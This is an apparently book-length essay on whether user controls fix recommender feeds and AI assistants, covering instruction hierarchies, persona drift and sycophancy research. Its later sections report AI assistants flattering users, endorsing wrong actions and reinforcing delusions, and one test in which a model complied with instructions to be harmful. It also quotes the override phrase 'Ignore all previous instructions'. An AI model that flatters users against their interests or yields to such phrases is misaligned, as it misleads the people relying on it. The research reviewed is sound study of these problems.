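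Protecting others does not always make a feed worse for its user. One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. It reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant loss in users' reported experience. Another added news from credible sources and reduced hostility by 0.044, but lowered reported experience by 0.068. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. It lowered reported experience by 0.064 and had no significant effect on hostility. A platform could start with changes like the first and consider those that make the feed worse for users later.

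People will not adjust a setting to correct an effect they don't notice, and they have even less reason to do so when the effect harms someone else. In Piccardi and colleagues' final survey, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything" of the reranking.

### Who would choose the wider values

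A ranking change that users can't notice but that alters their political feelings is also dangerous. Piccardi and colleagues could make people cooler towards their opponents about as easily as they could make them warmer. Their list of eight attitudes is also debatable. A voter might oppose a deal between the parties because it is unjust, and the rule that a post must express four attitudes only partly protects that voter's posts. Whoever picks the categories therefore has real power, even with good intentions.

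In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues describe how a company might add a value such as political diversity to a news recommender. Staff would first look for side effects, since seeing opposing views sometimes hardens people's own. They would then choose a way to measure diversity. For example, they could ask human raters whether a set of articles contains constructive contributions from several perspectives, and train a model to predict the raters' answers. They would test the new ranking on a small group, then limit how much later product changes could reduce diversity.

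Two of these steps involve more than engineering. The choice of measure determines what "diversity" means in practice. And if diversity rises but engagement falls in the test, people inside the company have to negotiate which matters more, and users and the public take part only if someone includes them.

The researchers' own list of values shows how hard it is to consult widely. They combined four earlier compilations, added ideas from other ethical traditions, and then surveyed about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, universities and civil society groups. They don't present the list as universal, and they stress that the values conflict. For instance, if people may say anything they like, others may feel threatened.

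Economists have a formal approach to combining what different people want, called social choice theory. Each person gets a utility function, *U*ᵢ, which gives a number to every possible outcome *x*, and a rule combines the numbers into one score for society. The simplest rule adds them:

*W*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*ₙ(*x*)

The sum can include people who never use the platform, and it can count a user's concern for others as well as for their own feed. But someone still has to decide whom to include, which outcomes to count, and whether some rights should hold even when violating them would produce a larger sum. Stray and colleagues conclude that "there is no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics". They also note that people may misstate their preferences to get a better result, as creators would if a platform asked how widely to show their work.

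Users could choose for themselves which values their feeds optimize. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. This gives them much more control than a list of topics would. Such control suits matters that concern only the user, but it does nothing about users who choose to fill their feeds with outrage.

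Stray and colleagues point to "digital juries" and citizens' assemblies as ways to address effects on other people. A panel of users or members of the public would make some of the decisions. In one small case, volunteers, food banks and other groups helped design the formula that matched surplus food from shops with drivers and recipients. Those groups shared a purpose, but the users of a global platform do not, and a panel's members could disagree about hostility as much as everyone else does.

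A panel could still be more legitimate than a product team if it answered a narrow question and published its reasons. It might decide how far a platform should demote posts that support political violence, and let users choose for themselves whether to see gardening videos, bad jokes or a compulsive feed. Some members should be people who don't use the platform, because what it promotes can harm them and they have no settings to change.

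## What a user's instructions change in an AI assistant

People who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can ask for a different tone, length or viewpoint in the same message as their question. An assistant is steerable if the user can change its behaviour through instructions, settings or stored memory. The control argument's fourth premise, that the system will carry out the user's choice, should be easiest to meet with AI assistants, because following instructions is what people use them for.

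### Five layers

A company trains an AI assistant on people's judgements before users give it any instructions. A language model first learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and the company then adjusts it to produce replies that people like. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the company trains the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Companies can also use feedback from ordinary users. In its release notes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that make ChatGPT frustrating.

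The developer also sets rules for the assistant. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both companies use these documents in training and can add hidden instructions to a user's conversation.

An operator is a business that builds a product on someone else's model and adds its own instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a tutoring service tells the model to give hints rather than solutions. A pupil who writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the full solution should get another hint.

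The user's standing preferences form the next layer. Some are settings, such as custom instructions that the user writes once and the product applies to every conversation. Others come from memory, the information the product has saved from earlier conversations. The last layer is the user's current request.

The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's settings and the request as one long sequence of text. It learns in training which text should take priority when two parts conflict, but no separate program enforces that priority. A request for a blunt tone only makes blunt replies more likely, whereas a muted word on X works as a filter. Later parts of the conversation can make blunt replies less likely again.

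### What an instruction leaves alone

In simplified form, training looks for the internal settings θ that maximize the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × *D*

Here *x* is the conversation so far, including any instructions, *y* is the reply, and *r* is the second model's predicted rating. *D* measures how far training has moved the assistant from its starting point, and β sets the weight given to *D*. The finished assistant draws each reply from the probabilities P(*y* | *x*, θ).

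An instruction changes the input *x*, but not the model's parameters θ or the reward *r*, which was the standard for a good reply. During the conversation, the assistant acts on tendencies that earned good ratings in the past. It doesn't calculate *r* as it replies, so it isn't secretly trying to get a good rating.

Those tendencies include following instructions, since raters generally prefer replies that do what the prompt asked. This is why asking for bluntness has any effect. But if raters also marked down harsh replies, even when the prompt asked for them, the model will tend to soften its replies, and each request for bluntness must overcome that tendency.

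An instruction to an assistant, like a topic chosen for a feed, doesn't change what the system is optimized for. But the user can tell the assistant which quality they dislike ("less praise"), which they can't do by choosing from a list of topics.

### A novelist asks for blunt criticism

In an invented example, a writer pastes the opening of a novel into a chat with an AI assistant and asks for blunt criticism with no praise. The assistant first replies bluntly that the first forty pages could be cut and that all the characters talk alike. The writer revises, pastes in more chapters, and mentions that the book is about a father who died last year. By the sixtieth exchange, the assistant begins its replies by thanking the writer for sharing and calls much the same dialogue "a promising start".

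The writer never withdrew the instruction, but it became a smaller share of the conversation. If it is twelve words long and each exchange takes 500 words, it makes up 2.4% of the text after one exchange and 0.04% after sixty. That share doesn't measure the instruction's influence, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Researchers suspect that the growing conversation outweighed the original instruction. The writer's thanks and the mention of the dead father are also more recent than the instruction, and both invite a gentle reply.

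It is hard for a writer to notice that an assistant has softened its criticism, because milder comments could also mean that the chapters have improved. The writer can check by opening a new conversation with memory switched off, giving the same instruction, pasting in the same chapter and comparing the two responses. This takes far less work than comparing copied TikTok accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

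Asking an assistant whether it remembers an instruction is a poor substitute for testing whether it follows it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes tests that set a rule, spend several turns on other topics, and then check whether the model still follows the rule. A model could restate the rule correctly when asked and break it one turn later.

### How long instructions last

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) contains the closest measurement to the writer's case. The researchers gave three models 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Each model went through every script three times, once with no style instruction, once with an instruction to be sarcastic, and once with an instruction to be "cold", meaning helpful but impersonal, without empathy or flattery. Another model,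 which the researchers had calibrated against five human raters, scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

The table shows how far the replies were from those the same model gave to the same messages without a style instruction.

| Model | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
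| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

All three models became warmer over time despite the instruction to be cold, but the instruction kept between 72% and 85% of its early effect late in the conversation. Sarcasm kept almost all of its effect in Gemini and lost about 60% of it in the other two models. By these figures, the novelist's critic would soften noticeably but would not become the default assistant. The cold style also faded about twice as fast in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

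Reani and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, which operators write and which normally carries more authority than a user's message. The same instruction may therefore have less effect than the table suggests when it comes from an ordinary user. But the study may also understate the effect. A language model wrote the users' side of the scripts in advance, so no user objected when the tone slipped, and all three models were well behind the best ones by late 2026.

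The researchers interpret the fading of the cold style as a sign of the companies' power over how assistants relate to people. That may be partly right, but instructions also fade where no company has a stake in the result. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play fictional characters, among them a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models slipped out of character and came to answer more like the same models with no character assigned. They slipped further when users brought practical tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than when users interviewed the character. The conversations fitted easily within the length the models could process, so the instruction was still there to follow. (They were also longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so most users will see less of this.)

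Models also do not always drift towards the default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely the internal activity of three open models matched the usual assistant persona, and shows all three moving away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The subject of a conversation evidently affects drift too, so some of the convergence that Reani and colleagues measured could come from both versions of a model responding to the same emotional messages.

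Assistants follow instructions even less reliably when users change them during a conversation. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 27% over 50 turns when users added or replaced requirements at random points. When new requirements replaced the old ones, though, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. This suggests that the novelist could restore much of the bluntness by asking for it again, but would have to notice when it faded and repeat the request, as TikTok users do with "Not Interested".

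An assistant is also less likely to follow every standing instruction when the list is long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, scored 4,800 attempts, and found that the share of essays obeying every rule fell as the number of rules rose. Some of the decline is simple arithmetic, since a model that obeys each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all of 10 rules in 82% of essays and all of 160 in about 4%. Someone with forty custom instructions should expect a few of them to fail in any given reply.

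In a separate test of instructions about values, Reani and colleagues told each model outright to be unethical and psychologically harmful. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 trials, and DeepSeek's service blocked all 100. Gemini complied every time. In this test, how far a user could steer an assistant towards bad conduct depended on the company that provided it.

### What OpenAI lets users change

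OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and no one can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by the operator's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines, mostly about style, rank last, and even a hint can override them. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

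The Spec also contains default principles at the user's level, including truthfulness and objectivity, which a user can override only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Users who want a one-sided answer have to ask for one, so they know that it is slanted.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the revision of 29 October 2026 kept this order. It dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow each person's preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model may take a particular perspective on request, but should not adopt one because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

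OpenAI justifies the small number of fixed rules by comparing AI to basic infrastructure, which very different people must be able to use. It gives operators wide latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. This argument resembles Hutt's and, like his, depends on users being able to go elsewhere, which a pupil can't do when the school has chosen the tutoring service.

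The revised Spec also addresses reflective preference. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its user, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz broadly approves, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

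These rules do not require the model to be gentle with the novelist. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks to be roasted, and the model should generally put that request above the Spec's default against abuse. The softening therefore falls short of OpenAI's own target. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, also reports significant gaps.

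### What Anthropic lets users change

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further as far as the operator allows. Users can ask for crude language or for blunt, even harsh, feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, provided there are no signs of risk. The constitution rules out white lies, so a user who asks for gentleness should still hear about the weak dialogue.

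Operators can restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the people using it. Anthropic reasons that businesses need to be able to rely on the restrictions they set, and users need to know that nobody can use the assistant against their basic interests. A few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter who asks.

Anthropic explains its reasons at length in the constitution because it wrote the document mainly for Claude and hopes that a model trained on reasons will handle unforeseen cases better than one trained on bare rules. This approach gives users less certainty about how Claude will handle a particular request than a numbered order of authority does. Anthropic also says Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

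### Memory and ratings

Users can control scope far better with language than with a feed's buttons. A writer can ask an assistant to be harsh about the plot and tactful about the chapter on the father, and can see within seconds whether the reply does so. Someone who asks a feed for fewer quarrels has to scroll for a while to find out whether the request worked. Of the four tests of effective control, assistants are weaker on duration and precedence. Trattner observes that platforms that accept written requests now weigh them much as a chatbot does.

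Memory lets a preference last beyond one conversation, but it can also lead the product to infer preferences from behaviour again. Suppose the novelist asks for kindness one evening after a publisher's rejection. If the product stores "prefers gentle feedback", the novelist may get soft criticism for months, the same problem Trattner describes in feeds.

The October revision addresses this case. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. OpenAI's models would pass the test of precedence if they followed these rules. Meta does not promise precedence when it speaks of "one signal among several."

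KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalized an answer as a check, since the Spec requires an accurate explanation. But a model that can state a rule while breaking it might also explain its use of memory incorrectly. Comparing its answers to the same question with memory on and off would give better evidence.

Users' ratings can affect an assistant more deeply than their instructions do. A novelist may ask for bluntness and still give a thumbs-down to the reply that hurt. The instruction affects one conversation, but the rating, if the company trains on it, becomes part of the standard for later models that everyone will use. Companies that train on ratings face the old question of whether to trust what people ask for or how they react when they get it.

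### Usage measures and advertising

OpenAI says its assistants, unlike engagement-optimized feeds, are not meant to encourage use for its own sake. The 2025 Model Spec forbids the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. In March 2026, OpenAI described this section of the Spec as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

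The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time benefits the user, and a log of conversations is no better evidence of that than a log of videos watched. A rule about the model's goals also doesn't cover how the company chooses which model to release. If staff test two versions and release the one that brings more people back the next day, usage has shaped the assistant, even though neither version was trained to increase it.

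Advertising gives AI companies more reason to maximize engagement. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised that the ads would not influence answers and said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In February, Anthropic said Claude would stay ad-free, partly because ads would give the company a reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return. Subscriptions create a weaker incentive of the same kind, since customers who lose interest stop paying.

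The companies say that neither usage nor advertising steers their assistants' answers. Users have to take this largely on trust, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the models that predict ratings or the usage figures they look at when choosing which version to release.

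## When users prefer flattering or companionable AI assistants

Companies train AI assistants on people's approval, so an assistant can learn to be sycophantic even if its maker sells no advertising. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes answers less accurate or goes against the users' interests.

The main problem with feeds was that people watch things they say they don't want. Some users of AI assistants say they want warmth and agreement, choose them when they can and rate them highly, and may still be worse off. This casts doubt on the second, third and sixth premises of the control argument: that people's statements are a better guide than their behaviour, that they will choose accordingly, and that what they want is the right target.

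### How rewarding approval produces flattery

People rate a reply highly because it is accurate or clear, but also because they enjoy being told they are right. They can easily tell whether an answer agrees with them, but they can't always check whether it is correct. An assistant trained on their ratings therefore gets some reward for agreeing, whether or not the user is right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as learning to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers.

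Companies combine users' ratings with other signals, such as tests of accuracy. In a simplified version with invented numbers, training scores each reply as

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

A frank reply has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5, and a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If *w*, the weight on approval, is 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A company that gives users' approval a little more weight can therefore push the model towards flattery without intending to.

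### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

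Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong call. After the release, it changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

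The ratings and the trial both measured revealed preference over a short period. The testers' judgement was more reflective because they compared the model with OpenAI's published principles, but they were staff, not users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether users would have tired of it.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offered more user control, including a choice of default personalities. That choice helps users who dislike flattery but does little for those who enjoy it and take it for an honest opinion.

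### The model users wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

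OpenAI (2026) said these users had wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

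The 0.1% figure understates the demand for GPT-4o because many people had no access to it, and those who did had to pick it over a newer default. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

The protesters said they wanted GPT-4o and kept choosing it, so their stated and revealed preferences agreed. They had also used the alternative, which makes their choice better informed than a thumbs-up. But it is not clear that they wanted sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before they protested, and someone can miss a warm manner or a good partner for creative work without wanting false praise.

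Users also disagree about sycophancy itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of users' discussions of ChatGPT, reports that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern. Some defenders compared it to a psychotherapist's acceptance. Critics worried that constant validation would lead people to cut off friends and family.

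### What sycophantic advice does to judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

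Three experiments then tested how sycophantic replies affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

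| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Whether the reply took people's side affected how right they felt and whether they would make amends. Neither a warm, informal tone nor being told that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made a significant difference.

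The comparison may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy, because the other model was critical rather than neutral. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, for the live chat, the researchers instructed this model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct.

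A newer set of studies used a neutral model for comparison. In one with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's study measured different outcomes, but this result is a reason to expect smaller effects when the alternative is an assistant that sets out several views.

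### What people choose when they can compare

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 228 people what kinds of support they wanted when facing a personal problem. Participants wanted understanding and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI, but considered practical advice equally important from either source.

In another of the studies, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabeled models: a sycophantic one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging model tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

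People said they looked to friends and family for validation, but most preferred the AI that provided it. This doesn't show that their first answer was wrong. They may have found that they liked getting validation from an AI, which they had not expected, or they may have been responding to how pleasant a short conversation felt. If a company made agreement the default, it would give the other 45.4% a style they had not chosen.

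In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned to the sycophantic model became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than users of the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Few users would connect such a small change with a setting on their assistant.

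People might choose differently if they knew which model was sycophantic. Cheng's preprint suggests this but did not test it. People can recognize sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when nobody had mentioned sycophancy. Repeating Ibrahim's choice with labels on the three models would show how much of the preference remains.

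### Conversations that users rate highly and may regret

Anthropic has looked for similar problems in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. In one pattern, people asked Claude dozens of times what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its words unchanged.

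Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software. Willison quotes a separate Anthropic analysis of requests for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

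Sharma's team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as when someone regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote "it wasn't me". But it stayed above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief.

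Given the last result, reflection may not correct a bad preference. A person can regret a message after seeing how it was received, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy will reflect with that belief in mind. A reflective preference has to be informed, and asking the same user again later doesn't supply the missing information.

The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which is not harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

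The team then tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer. For 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of deference, they had it pick the best of up to 32 replies. This didn't much change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. Training on a broader standard than raw approval therefore seems not to worsen the problem, but doesn't reliably fix it.

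### Wanting an assistant and liking it

People can keep wanting something after they have stopped enjoying it much, as some smokers do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI companionship. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and disclosed things about themselves. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

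At first, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. People who used the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. They were in a slightly better mood after conversations, but their emotional and social health was no better at the end of the month.

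The researchers treated this sadness as a measure of wanting, and sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less are the worrying group, but the table covers users of every version, and random variation would put some people in each cell. Comparing versions is more informative. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

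These results make the protests over GPT-4o harder to interpret. Users could have been sad to lose the model because it was a valued tool or because using it was a habit that had stopped giving them much pleasure, and the protests would look the same in either case. The same ambiguity arises when users return to an engagement-driven feed. Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment, and that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of warmth. They warn that a choice between a friendly and a professional personality may seem superficial but can change what people later want from AI.

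Companies can still let users choose an assistant's personality. But the warm one has its greatest advantage on the first day, so, as with feeds, it would be better to ask users again after they have spent a few weeks with each.

### Letting adults choose warmth or agreement

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults based on "treating adults like adults", and promised fewer "preachy" responses. There are good reasons for this approach. Adults are free to choose friends who always take their side, and someone who has been criticized all day may want an hour of encouragement while knowing that it isn't an impartial judgment. The average harms in these experiments were modest, and the severe cases Anthropic reported were rare, though rare cases still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

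Users may also have good reasons for wanting support that a researcher can't see. A woman who asks an assistant to back her decision to leave her husband may have thought about it for years. An assistant that insists on presenting his side would be putting its judgement above hers while knowing much less about her situation. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI which substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering that person, even if the aim is to help.

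These arguments are strong for warmth, which did not affect people's judgement in Cheng's experiment, but weaker for agreement. Someone who asks "Was I unfair to her?" usually wants to find out, and an assistant that would say no whatever had happened can't help them do that.

### A floor of honesty

One answer is a minimum standard of honesty that users cannot turn off. They could make an assistant as affectionate, brief or encouraging as they liked, but it would never tell them something false when they were relying on the answer, or present automatic agreement as an assessment. Anthropic's ban on white lies moves toward such a standard, while OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that users can explicitly override.

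Defenders of a floor can say that it isn't paternalism, because it gives people information without overriding their decisions. A bystander who tells Mill's man that the bridge is unsafe doesn't stop him from crossing, and a user who hears that a friend may have a point can still refuse to apologize. A floor also makes the choice of personality meaningful, since users can safely pick a warm assistant only if warmth doesn't change the facts they get. And when sycophantic advice makes someone less willing to make amends, the interests of the other person in the quarrel are also a reason for honesty.

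This defence works less well for someone who knowingly asks for flattery. If a user writes "Tell me my poem is wonderful, whatever you think of it", praise doesn't deceive him. Refusing him for his own good would be paternalistic and rather petty. The assistant could treat the praise as a performance he requested.

A standing setting is different because the user may forget it. The same man might choose "always encouraging" in March because of his poems, then ask in November whether he can stop taking a medicine. If he has forgotten the setting, he will read the answer as advice. A floor should therefore allow flattery as a performance but end it when the user asks something he is likely to act on. The assistant has to judge when that is, and it will sometimes spoil a game that the user understood. This is slightly paternalistic, but probably worth accepting.

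A minimum standard also needs limits, because many questions about a quarrel have no answer that an assistant could look up. The standard should cover facts and require a sincere assessment when the user asks for one, but it should not require the assistant to volunteer moral verdicts. The critical model in Cheng's live chats would not meet this standard either, because it was instructed to find fault whatever the user had done. Ibrahim's neutral model, which presented several perspectives, comes closer.

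### What eight states allege against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer protection law and accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

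OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

If they are, the fact that users wanted an agreeable assistant would be a weak defence. The complaint about adults is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and people can't consent to a risk that a company has hidden from them. Parental controls and break reminders may help teenagers and heavy users, but they don't make an assistant less likely to agree with a delusion.
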